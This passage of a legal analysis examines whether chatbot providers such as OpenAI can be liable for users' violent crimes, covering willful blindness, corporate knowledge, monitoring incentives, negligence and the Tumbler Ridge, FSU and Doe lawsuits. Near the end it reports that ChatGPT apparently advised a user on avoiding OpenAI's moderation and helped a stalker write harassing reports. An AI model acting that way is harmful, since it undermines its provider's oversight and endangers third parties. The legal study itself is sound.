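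The appeals court ruled for eBay on this claim in 2010. The judges relied on the wording of an earlier trademark case, which made a supplier liable for continuing to serve "one whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing. They took "one" to mean an identifiable seller, so eBay could be liable only if it had some knowledge of which listings were fake. Tiffany's letters and test purchases had not identified current sellers. When Tiffany reported a listing, eBay removed it within a day.

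The judges then warned that a service may not shield itself from learning of particular infringements "by looking the other way". eBay had not done so. It spent as much as $20 million a year on trust and safety, and its fraud software searched for about 90 keywords chosen to catch fake Tiffany goods. It had declined to screen every Tiffany listing before publication, but the federal trial court in Manhattan held in *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc.* (S.D.N.Y. 2008) that trademark law did not require this. According to a case note by Stanford CIS (2008), a law-school research centre, the trial judge refused a broader definition of blindness because the requirement of specific knowledge would disappear if general suspicion plus a failure to search were enough.

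The same appeals court later applied these ideas to a landlord in *Omega v. 375 Canal* (2021). K&L Gates' *Manufacturers Must Not be Blind to Their Rights Against Counterfeiters* describes the decision as reaffirming the eBay standard, but this time the plaintiff won. Traders had repeatedly sold counterfeits in the landlord's building on Canal Street in New York, and the watchmaker Omega did not have to prove that the landlord knew which trader was selling the fake watches. The judges reasoned that once a defendant has cause to suspect infringement, its liability depends on how it responds. Genuine efforts to stop the infringement would count in its favour even if they failed.

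In *Viacom v. YouTube*, the media company Viacom sued YouTube over tens of thousands of video clips. YouTube relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects a website from copyright claims over users' uploads if, among other conditions, the website doesn't know of the infringement or acts quickly once it does. The Act doesn't require a company to monitor its service to receive this protection.

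In 2012, an appeals court revived Viacom v. YouTube, which the trial judge had dismissed. According to Olshan's *Second Circuit Reverses DMCA Summary Judgment Grant in Viacom v. YouTube*, the judges thought employees' internal messages could show that the company knew of specific infringements. JD Supra quotes one message in which an employee proposed leaving some material up until CNN's lawyers complained. The judges also held that willful blindness could prove knowledge under the DMCA, though only of specific infringements. The advocacy group Public Knowledge notes that this was much narrower than Viacom's argument, which treated the failure to filter uploads as blindness.

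Finlay-Hunt argues in *Who's Leading the Blind?* that the ruling caused confusion by accepting the doctrine of willful blindness without explaining it further. It is not obvious how someone can be willfully blind to a particular clip they have never seen. The clearest example would be an executive who receives a link to a clip, strongly suspects it is pirated, and refuses to open it.

Viacom lost again when the case returned to the trial court in *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (S.D.N.Y. 2013). YouTube listed 63,060 disputed clips, and neither side could show which ones YouTube's staff had known about. A founder's memo had mentioned that clips of well-known shows were still on the site, without identifying them. Finding them would have meant checking more than 450 clips, and the judge held that YouTube had no duty to do that. Viacom also offered evidence that YouTube had disabled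 a feature for flagging infringement, declined to build automatic alerts for copyright owners, and cut back its own monitoring. The judge ruled that YouTube kept its legal protection even if it limited its monitoring, whatever the motive.

That ruling would be very helpful to a chatbot provider if it applied outside copyright, but it rests on a statute in which Congress said that websites don't have to look for infringement. Criminal law has no such general rule. Even in copyright, *Cox* has since made intent the test for this sort of liability, so knowledge alone would no longer win a case like Aimster's, although the tutorial might still prove inducement. The older cases are now mainly useful for showing how judges distinguish suspicion about a service from knowledge about a particular user.

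### Whose knowledge counts

A company has no mind, so courts attribute its employees' knowledge to it. The starting point in federal criminal law is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), in which a railway's assistant traffic manager paid illegal rebates to a favoured customer. As Just Security explains, the Supreme Court held that a corporation can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts apply a similar rule to what employees learn at work, and the employee doesn't have to be senior.

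Under these rules, an unread flag is not knowledge in the ordinary criminal sense, because no employee knows what it says. Civil law can be stricter. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs many American business dealings, an organisation has notice of a fact once reasonable diligence would have brought it to the attention of the person handling the transaction. A company therefore can't avoid notice by leaving a letter unopened. A court in an injury case might find that reasoning persuasive for flags, but a criminal court should not use it to establish knowledge, because it is a rule about diligence.

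The flag could still support a finding of willful blindness if a manager knew how reliable it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider's software flags 1,000 conversations as threats and past checks show that 5% of such flags are correct. The manager can be confident that about 50 of the threats are real, but he has no reason to think any given user is probably dangerous. Now suppose the software gives 20 of the conversations its highest score, and flags with that score are usually correct 90% of the time. A manager who knows this and forbids anyone to open the 20 is in much the same position as Pentalpha. He knows that each of those particular accounts probably contains a real threat, and he has taken a step to avoid confirming it.

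It is even harder to decide what a company knows when software reviews the conversations. OpenAI already uses reasoning models for this, and according to Just Security, courts will probably consider whether an AI agent's acts can bind a company as an employee's do. If courts extended that idea to knowledge, a provider might be held to know everything its software had correctly labelled, and there would be almost no legal difference between scanning a chat and reading it. That would be a large step, because the rule in *New York Central* assumes an employee who can have a guilty mind.

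A reviewer's job is to read flagged chats, so what she learns from them normally counts as the company's knowledge, and managers can't erase it by overruling her. When she reads a threat, she knows that the user typed it. But her conclusion that the user will carry it out is a prediction, and her managers may honestly think she is wrong.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, some OpenAI employees reportedly feared real violence, but the company's leaders decided that the posts did not justify a referral. If that account is right, the company knew what the user had written and that some of its staff were alarmed. It is much more doubtful that the company knew of a plan to kill. Willful blindness doesn't fit well either, because people at the company looked at the posts and argued about them. The staff's warnings would be better evidence of recklessness or negligence. The case for willful blindness would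 be stronger if a manager had told the reviewers to stop writing such reports because he didn't want to see them.

Canada's rule for corporate guilt is narrower. For crimes of intent or knowledge, its Criminal Code generally requires the involvement of a "senior officer", someone who helps set policy or manages an important part of the business. An ordinary reviewer would not qualify, so a prosecutor would need to show what the reviewer's superiors knew or deliberately avoided learning.

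**Facts scattered among employees.** In a large company, several employees may each know a harmless fact that would reveal a crime if anyone put the facts together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 each by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but didn't. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew them all. A federal appeals court approved the instruction and upheld the conviction.

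Supporters of collective knowledge argue that a company shouldn't escape liability by splitting up its work. Critics reply that the theory can make a company guilty of knowing something that no person knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court threw out a civil fraud verdict because the jury had been allowed to find guilty knowledge by combining what different employees innocently knew. Even in the bank's case, the theory may have mattered less than its fame suggests. The offence required willfulness as well as knowledge, and the jurors could find willfulness if they decided that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty, which is close to willful blindness.

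The argument for pooling employees' knowledge to show what a company knew is most plausible where the law already requires the company to collect the information. A bank, for example, has to add up a customer's withdrawals, and a pipeline operator has to keep track of its pipes. In 2015 a federal judge in California let prosecutors use the theory against the utility PG&E over a gas-pipeline explosion, partly because the company had a legal duty to prevent safety violations. To the extent that a chatbot provider has no duty to connect its users' conversations, the argument is weaker.

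Suppose a provider's reviewer reads an anonymous plan to attack a school, a billing clerk can see the user's name, and a third employee remembers banning someone with that name for threats. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, these facts together might give the provider knowledge of a particular dangerous person. But the doctrine has never applied across separate companies. If the provider has the text and an integrator has the name, neither is automatically treated as knowing what the other knows.

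### Five ways of not knowing

Most designs that would leave a provider ignorant of its users' crimes also protect privacy, and a company can sincerely want to protect privacy even if it is also glad of the ignorance. Under the wording of *Global-Tech*, a company that encrypts chats to keep out hackers has not acted "to avoid learning" about crime, even though encryption has that effect. But this defence could fail. In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), a case about a woman who drove a relative's car with marijuana in the boot, a federal appeals court held that prosecutors must prove that a defendant deliberately chose not to investigate, but need not prove why.

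The best argument that a large provider is willfully blind if it never scans chats is that it is practically certain some users are planning crimes, owns software that could find many of them, and chooses not to run it. The eBay judges quoted an earlier trademark case in which another court described willful blindness as suspecting wrongdoing and deliberately failing to investigate. The provider can reply that it suspects nobody in particular. A telephone company is equally certain that criminals use its lines, and few people would call it blind for not listening. Under *Giovannetti* and the eBay rulings, this reply should usually succeed, but it fails once somebody warns the provider about a particular account. If a mother writes that her son is planning a shooting with the chatbot's help, and the company refuses to open his chats because of what it might find, its general policy of protecting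 privacy is a poor excuse for ignoring her.

**Switching off alerts for violence.** A provider that scans for spam and fraud but disables its alerts for violence has taken an active step, knowing what those alerts tend to find. Prosecutors used comparable evidence against Backpage, the classified-advertising site. According to Just Security, the indictment alleged that Backpage had artificially capped the number of alerts it sent to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. The provider's best answer is that alerts for violence are mostly wrong. Thrillers, history homework and angry diaries would fill the queue, and reviewers would read people's private distress for little benefit. YouTube kept its legal protection after similar choices, but only under its special statute. A jury would probably want to know what the managers wrote to each other at the time. A test showing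 99 false alarms in every 100 alerts would support the privacy explanation, while a message saying "if we see these, we'll have to report them" would nearly disprove it. Even then, a prosecutor would have to connect the decision to a particular user or crime, unless the court took the broader approach of *Aimster*.

**Flagging without review.** This is the most dangerous of the five for a provider, because its own software has picked out particular accounts, which supplies the specificity missing in Tiffany and Viacom, and opening a conversation takes a minute. The provider can reply that an automated flag is only a guess and that the flags serve another purpose, such as making the model refuse or suspending the account without human review. That is a reasonable design, since some users would rather have software close their account by mistake than have a stranger read their chats. The defence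 is much weaker if the flags lead to no action, or if the company reviews flags about unpaid bills but not those about murder.

Deleting chat logs on a short schedule, before anyone can check them, looks like a deliberate action to avoid the truth. Unlike a decision not to scan, it can't be reversed when a warning arrives. But deletion prevents the company from knowing what the logs contained only if nobody looked first. If reviewers open serious flags within two days and the logs are deleted after thirty, the company has had a chance to find out. It can also give good reasons for a uniform schedule, such as protecting users' chats from hackers. The timing of the decision to delete matters more as evidence than how long the company keeps logs. A schedule adopted years earlier for every user is poor evidence of willful blindness, whereas deleting one suspicious account's chats ahead of schedule,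 after a flag, is strong evidence. If the company deletes them to obstruct an investigation, it also commits a separate crime.

If a chatbot provider encrypted conversations so that it couldn't read them, a prosecutor would start from *Aimster*, where the company sold a service that it expected criminals to use and built it so that it could never catch them. This kind of encryption is harder for a chatbot than for a messaging app, because a model has to process the text rather than just carry it. The provider must therefore run the model on the user's own device or in sealed hardware that its staff can't inspect. Apple has used both methods since 2024. Either side could cite the expense. A company might spend the money to stay ignorant, but it is more likely to do so because customers want confidential advice about their health or their marriage, and it can prove that demand in a way that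 Aimster did not. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which works without anyone reading the conversation. Such a provider has a good answer to Judge Posner's question about the value of encryption, provided that it didn't advertise the service to people who had something to hide from the police.

### Blindness and purpose

Even a clear case of willful blindness proves only knowledge. As Just Security notes, prosecutors can use it where an offence requires that the defendant acted knowingly, but aiding and abetting usually requires intent that the crime succeed. A manager who refuses to open twenty alarming chats may want to avoid work, bad publicity or unwelcome legal advice without wanting anyone to die.

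*Global-Tech* does not change this. Pentalpha was urging its customers to sell the fryers, so its purpose in bringing about the sales was clear, and willful blindness was needed only to show that it knew of the patent. A chatbot provider that has not promoted a crime has no comparable purpose, and willful blindness can't supply one. If a provider has promoted a crime, for example by advertising to fraudsters, its managers can't escape liability by avoiding the details of each fraud.

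The doctrine has more force where knowledge is enough, as under Washington State's accomplice statute. It also has more force in Canada. In *R v Briscoe* (2010), a man drove a group to a secluded place where others raped and murdered a 13-year-old girl. He had told them to do whatever they wanted but said he didn't want to see anything. The Alberta Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not considered whether the driver was willfully blind to their plan, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed. Willful blindness could substitute for knowledge of what the killers intended, although prosecutors still had to prove he meant to help them. A provider whose managers talked about a particular user in that way would be at serious legal risk under the same rule.

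### The incentive not to look

Willful blindness applies to a company that deliberately avoids confirming a probable crime. It does little about a company that never looks closely enough to form a suspicion, and that company may face less legal risk than a competitor with a good monitoring team. Reviewing a chat can turn a company's general knowledge into specific knowledge, and disagreements among reviewers leave a record that a plaintiff's lawyer can use. The debate inside OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge posts is now among the most damaging facts alleged against it, and that debate would not have happened if the company had never scanned its chats.

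An invented example shows how strong the incentive not to look can be. Suppose two chatbot providers each have 100 users who will commit a violent crime unless someone intervenes. The first provider never reviews chats and stops none of the crimes, but courts hold it liable in only one case because its ignorance is usually a good defence. The second reviews chats and stops 60 of the crimes. In the other 40, its staff saw something and misjudged it, and courts hold it liable in eight.

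| Provider | Crimes that still happen | Share that lead to liability | Cases it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Reviews chats | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Reviews chats, with good-faith protection | 40 | 2% | 0.8 |

The second provider prevents most of the harm but loses eight times as many cases. The real figures are unknown, and the result could reverse if juries punished companies for not monitoring. Even so, a cautious lawyer might well advise a provider to monitor less.

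Tiffany's supporters made a similar argument against eBay, that a rule requiring specific knowledge would leave the company with no reason to search for fakes. The appeals court, whose opinion WIPO reproduces, replied that eBay already had a market incentive to search, since it risked losing customers who bought counterfeits. In the last six weeks of 2004 alone, 125 of them complained. This incentive is weaker for chatbot providers, because the people whom a violent user hurts are mostly not customers whose business the provider could lose. Bad publicity gives the provider some reason to look, but it mainly follows the rare cases that reach the news.

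One remedy is to protect monitoring that a company does in good faith, as in the last row of the table. Under Article 7 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, the services it covers do not lose their protection from liability merely because they voluntarily search for illegal content with care and in good faith. American environmental regulators similarly reduce penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Courts could achieve some of this without a statute by following the reasoning in *Omega*, under which a defendant's real efforts count in its favor even when they fail.

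The difficulty is deciding how far the protection should go. If it covers only searching, a provider still faces liability for whatever it finds and misjudges, so it still has an incentive not to look. If it also covers the decision that follows, a company could read a detailed murder plan, do nothing and use its monitoring as a defence. A sensible compromise would protect reasonable mistakes about ambiguous chats but not a failure to act on a plan that reviewers had recognised as real. The Tumbler Ridge families would then be arguing about whether OpenAI made a reasonable mistake in June 2025 or failed to act on a recognised plan, and the answer would depend on the content of the chats and what each person who read them thought.

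Alternatively, courts could make ignorance more expensive. If they held the first provider liable in ten cases out of 100 rather than one, reviewing chats would be cheaper than not reviewing them, even without any protection. But that would also push every provider to read more of its users' private conversations, including providers that had chosen encryption for honest reasons.

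## Foreseeability and the duty of care to victims

A victim who sues a provider for negligence must show that the provider owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this caused their injury, and that a court can compensate the loss. They don't have to prove that anyone at the company knew about the crime. Not knowing is a good defense to a charge of aiding and abetting, but in a negligence suit the failure to notice may be the basis of the claim. Foreseeability matters in different ways to duty, care and cause.

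### Duty, care and cause

In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a man was injured when his trenching machine hit an underground electric cable where a utility employee had marked the ground as safe. The Florida Supreme Court explained that a judge deciding whether the utility owed a duty should consider only whether its activity created a general "zone of risk", which supplying electricity clearly does. Whether this particular injury was foreseeable was a question about cause, normally for the jury.

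California judges also decide whether a duty exists for a whole category of conduct. A chatbot that gives violent people advice about weapons can foreseeably lead to shootings, so foreseeability is easy to show. But under *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), judges may limit the duty after weighing other factors, such as how closely the conduct is connected to the injury and how heavy a burden the duty would place on the defendant and the community.

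Whether the defendant took enough care depends on how likely the harm was in the particular situation. Learned Hand, the judge who threw out the sugar sellers' convictions in *Falcone*, expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

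Juries rarely put numbers into the Hand formula, but it explains why a small chance of a massacre can justify a simple check without justifying a burdensome one.

To establish cause, the plaintiff must show two things. The first is that the injury would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken care, which is a question of fact that doesn't depend on foresight. The second is that the injury is of the kind whose risk made the conduct careless. Handing a child a loaded gun is careless because the child might shoot somebody. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, the adult's carelessness caused the injury, but the adult is not liable for it because the risk of a broken toe is not why loaded guns should be kept away from children.

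### When the injury is another person's crime

Courts used to treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal chain. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a derailed tank car leaked petrol into a street in Louisville, and a man struck a match that caused an explosion. Kentucky's highest court said the railway could be liable if he had only been lighting a cigar, but not if he had ignited the vapour on purpose, because the railway did not have to anticipate malice.

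The modern rule appears in the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that American judges often follow. A crime does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime was one of the things that made the defendant's conduct careless. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), for example, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole the owner's jewellery. The decorator was liable because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

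The rule has limits. In *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), a man drove his car through a nursery's fence to kill children, and two died. Their parents argued that the nursery was careless to have only a flimsy fence beside a busy street, whatever the driver intended. The California Supreme Court ruled for the nursery because, even if an accident was foreseeable, nothing had suggested that someone would use a car to murder children there. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada also ruled for a garage that had left a car unlocked with the keys inside. Two teenagers stole it and crashed, and one suffered a serious brain injury. Theft was foreseeable, but the evidence did not show that the garage should have expected a thief to drive dangerously and hurt someone.

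Suppose a provider bans a user for describing shootings and then carelessly lets him open another account. If he shoots someone with the chatbot's help, his crime doesn't break the chain of causation between the provider's carelessness and the victim's injury, because violence was the reason for keeping him out. If he uses the new account to cheat a pensioner, the pensioner has a much weaker claim. OpenAI therefore gains little in the shooting suits by arguing that someone else fired the gun. Its better arguments are that it had no duty to prevent the shooting, that it could not have foreseen it, or that the shooting would have happened anyway.

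### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

People in common-law countries generally have no duty to protect a stranger from another person. Someone who overhears a murder plot in a bar, for example, can generally keep quiet without being liable to the victim's family. The best-known American exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a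 patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The state legislature later narrowed the rule, and a therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

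The duty in *Tarasoff* came from the therapist's special relationship with the patient. A therapist examines patients, is trained to assess them, and can sometimes have a dangerous one committed. A chatbot provider does none of this, even for a user who treats the chatbot as a therapist. The closest federal precedent in California, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), favours the provider. A man died after buying drugs from someone he had met on a discussion website, and an appeals court held that a website has no special relationship with its users merely because it hosts and recommends their posts.

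Plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI does more than host content. Its model writes half of the conversation, and its staff assess whether particular users are dangerous. That assessment makes the company look more like a therapist than the website in *Dyroff* did. But a court might hesitate to rely on it, because if assessing users were enough to create a duty, providers would have another reason not to assess them.

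Describing violence is different from threatening it. Therapists often hear violent fantasies and need not report most of them. A user's plain statement that he will kill his manager on Friday would qualify as a serious threat if he had made it to a therapist, but it is doubtful whether he has communicated it to anyone when only software has processed it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, reviewers read the posts from June 2025, so the dispute is about how serious the threat was. OpenAI says its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning.

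In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a teenager who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because the threat covered every child in the area rather than an identifiable victim, and a general warning would have achieved little. A threat against "the school" is more specific than that threat but less specific than the one against Tatiana Tarasoff. A school can be contacted and has a few hundred known pupils, so a warning would be of some use. Public accounts of the June posts mention scenarios of gun violence but do not identify a target.

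Other states define this duty differently. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington's highest court extended a psychiatrist's duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff*, partly because it doubted that psychiatrists can predict violence. A reviewer who has only a transcript is less able to predict it than a psychiatrist.

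OpenAI probably has the stronger argument about therapists. But *Tarasoff* is an exception to the rule that people have no duty to protect strangers, and a plaintiff needs an exception to that rule only when the complaint is that the defendant failed to act.

### Failing to warn and making things worse

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument because that rule protects people who fail to help, and the station had created the danger by encouraging the race. The station therefore owed the motorist a duty of care even without a special relationship.

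Many claims against chatbot providers combine the two kinds of complaint, alleging for example that OpenAI should have called the police and that ChatGPT made things worse by helping a user choose a time. OpenAI can't answer the second complaint by showing that it is not a therapist, but it can argue that an accurate answer to a general question adds too little to the danger. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video app hit a family's car and killed a child. The parents said Apple should have built the app to lock while someone was driving. A California appeals court held that Apple owed them no duty and that the driver's conduct, not the design, was the legal cause. Plaintiffs suing chatbot providers reply that FaceTime works the same way for every caller, while ChatGPT writes a new answer to each message.

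Three other theories lie between silence and active help.

Negligent entrustment means supplying something to a person when the supplier knows or has reason to know that the person is likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store sold a rifle to a man so drunk that a clerk had to fill in the form for him. He then shot his former girlfriend, and the Florida Supreme Court allowed the claim. For chatbots, the theory is strongest when staff have read an account's conversations and left the account open. It is weaker when a banned user signs up again under another address, since the company doesn't recognise the user. Defendants will also argue that a chatbot is a service and that entrustment covers only physical things such as cars and guns.

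A company can also take on a duty voluntarily, which lawyers call an undertaking. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on the light, the government could be liable for letting it go out, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). OpenAI tells the public that it looks for violent users and refers dangerous ones to the police. But under the Restatement, a company that carries out an undertaking carelessly is generally liable only if it increased the danger, took over someone else's duty, or led someone to rely on it. The people of Tumbler Ridge were in no more danger than if OpenAI had never looked, and nobody there seems to have taken fewer precautions because of its monitoring. A woman who complains to the company and is told that it is dealing with the matter has a better claim, because she may then put off going to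 court.

A claim for defective design is about the product rather than the company's dealings with one user. In California, a plaintiff can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary users would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Bystanders can sue as well as customers, and a manufacturer must allow for foreseeable misuse. A safer chatbot design might end the conversation after repeated violent requests, or connect a harmless-looking question to what the user said the week before. The plaintiff must also persuade the judge that a chatbot is a product, since this kind of liability does not normally cover services or ideas.

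In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a companion-chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She also found that the mother had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. The parties later settled, so no jury considered whether the company had been careless. The case differs from one in which a user shoots a stranger, because the person who died was the user. The stranger has no dealings with the company, and the user's crime comes between the app's design and the injury.

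### The Tumbler Ridge suits

No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI owed a duty of care to the victim of a user's crime. The most advanced cases are probably those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in San Francisco. Bond reports that thirty people who were at the shooting, including students, filed complaints on 2 September 2026. They brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, selling a defective product, failing to warn, and aiding and abetting the shooter. For the aiding and abetting claim, they would have to prove conscious participation.

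British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 21 September. It alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police, and that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province bases the allegation about Altman on what unnamed insiders told The Wall Street Journal, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). It therefore still has to find witnesses or documents that prove the allegation. Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, has called it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions did not prioritise safety, or that public relations played a part, MobileSyrup reports.

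The province wants damages for the cost of a replacement school, mental-health care and other recovery work, along with an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Before it sued, the Government of British Columbia (2026) said that any action would be separate from the families' suits, and likened it to its cases against tobacco and opioid companies. According to kylaleelawyer, failure to warn is a real but difficult theory, and the province is trying to recover its own costs. Recovering those costs is also difficult, because British Columbia passed special statutes to recover health costs from tobacco and opioid companies but has none for chatbots. American courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services, such as policing, from a wrongdoer. The cost of replacing a building may be easier to recover than the cost of counselling.

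OpenAI first responded that the Tumbler Ridge suits belong in Canada. A US judge can dismiss a case if a foreign court is a much more suitable place to hear it. The company points out that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating companies based in the state. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) adds that the witnesses include police officers and mental-health providers whom a California court could not compel to testify. The plaintiffs can answer that the decision not to call the police was probably made at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and that British Columbia itself chose to sue there.

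The choice of court could matter a great deal. Canada has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, and British Columbia does not compensate families for grief. The province's Apology Act also bars courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault, so a judge there could not treat Altman's letter as one, while a California jury might well see the letter.

Canadian law also limits duties to protect strangers. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty of care to a woman injured by a drunken guest on his way home. The Court contrasted them with bars, which make money from drinking and can monitor it. A provider that charges for a chatbot and reviews conversations is more like a bar than a private host.

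OpenAI also moved to dismiss on the merits. The unredacted motion became public on 7 December, weeks after the company filed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", which applies when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. If Judge Corley agrees, she could dismiss the claim that the company should have called the police. The claims about what ChatGPT told Jesse Van Rootselaar would need separate analysis.

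Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the user's chats selectively. The company says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support OpenAI's defense of ChatGPT's design, since they suggest that the safeguards usually worked, but they don't show how often the safeguards failed. If she made 2,000 dangerous requests, for example, ChatGPT would have answered about 200. The magazine Mother Jones has reported that some of ChatGPT's answers advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation.

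The refusals may also help the plaintiffs on foreseeability. A model that refuses one user 1,800 times has classed 1,800 requests as unacceptable, and a jury could think that a reasonable company would count refusals automatically and send such an account to a reviewer. OpenAI might reply that many refusals concern things other than violence, or that one persistent user can receive dozens in an evening. The dates of the refusals will matter as much as the total. Those before the June ban are evidence of what the reviewers could have seen. Later refusals, on the second account, are relevant to whether OpenAI should have noticed that someone like the banned user had returned.

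The two sides also disagree about changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in autumn 2025. The plaintiffs say the changes made it easier for her to get violent content. According to OpenAI, she complained about the new version after a run of cautious answers, said she would use another company's model, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. If so, some of her planning may have happened elsewhere, which would weaken the causal link. But even with much less use, a few conversations could still have mattered.

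The province's claim about one telephone call raises the hardest question of fact, which is whether the call would have prevented the shooting. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 70% chance that the police would have acted on a referral in June 2025, and a 60% chance that their action would have prevented the shooting eight months later. The chance that the call would have saved the victims is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The plaintiffs would lose, because they must show that the call would more likely than not have saved the victims. If both figures were 75%, the chance would be about 56%, and the plaintiffs would win on this question.

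Both sides could cite the earlier police visits to the home. The families' lawyers could argue that a referral would have reached officers who knew the household and took the danger seriously. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the police already knew she was at risk, and that removing guns from the home once had not prevented the attack. In *Tarasoff*, the police were alerted to the danger but released the man.

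Plaintiffs may also cite OpenAI's change of policy. American evidence rules generally stop them from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove earlier carelessness, because companies would otherwise be slower to improve. But that rule wouldn't apply if OpenAI adopted its looser referral criteria before the shooting, which Ann O'Leary's letter leaves possible. The plaintiffs could then argue that a reasonable company would have checked its recent bans against the new criteria.

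### Florida State University, Doe and Gates

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the Florida State University shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. "OpenAI knew this would happen," she said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Her claim is about violence by users in general, so it mainly helps establish a duty of care, for which a general risk is enough under *McCain*.

Her lawyers rely on Phoenix Ikner's messages to prove carelessness. According to CyberScoop, they allege that his requests "cumulatively" gave reason for concern that he had a plan, possibly one specific to the university he attended. They also allege that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a substantial factor in the death. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In its motion to dismiss, it argues that it could not have known what Ikner was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable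 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI has a stronger defense against the failure-to-warn claim here than in the Tumbler Ridge suits, since there is no public evidence that an employee read Ikner's chats before the attack. He asked his most pointed questions within hours of it, so even a careful reviewer might have read them too late. Judging the messages "cumulatively" also risks hindsight bias, since Joshi's lawyers chose them after the attack. Her lawyers have a better argument about design, because ChatGPT itself processed each question as it arrived. They can argue that a safer model would have connected Ikner's suicidal messages to his questions about guns and refused to continue.

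In *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in April 2026, a woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and that he used it to harass and stalk her. She says he used the chatbot to write clinical-looking reports about her mental health, which he sent to people she knew. According to her complaint, OpenAI's software shut down his account in August 2025 for activity involving mass-casualty weapons, and a reviewer restored it the next day. She says she reported him to OpenAI in November, and that the company called her report serious but did not follow up. Her lawyers said OpenAI agreed to suspend the account after she went to court but refused her other demands, including that it tell her if he tried to return.

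If Doe can prove those allegations, she avoids most of the difficulties in the shooting cases. She was an identifiable victim, she alerted the company herself, and a person there had already looked at the account. Her case resembles *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), in which a mother telephoned a Missouri gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a gun, and within hours she killed her father with it. Missouri's highest court let the mother sue for negligent entrustment. A chatbot is less dangerous than a gun, and OpenAI can argue that the man would have harassed Doe without it. But part of Doe's claim concerns material that ChatGPT helped him write, and the chatbot's contribution to that harm is easier to trace.

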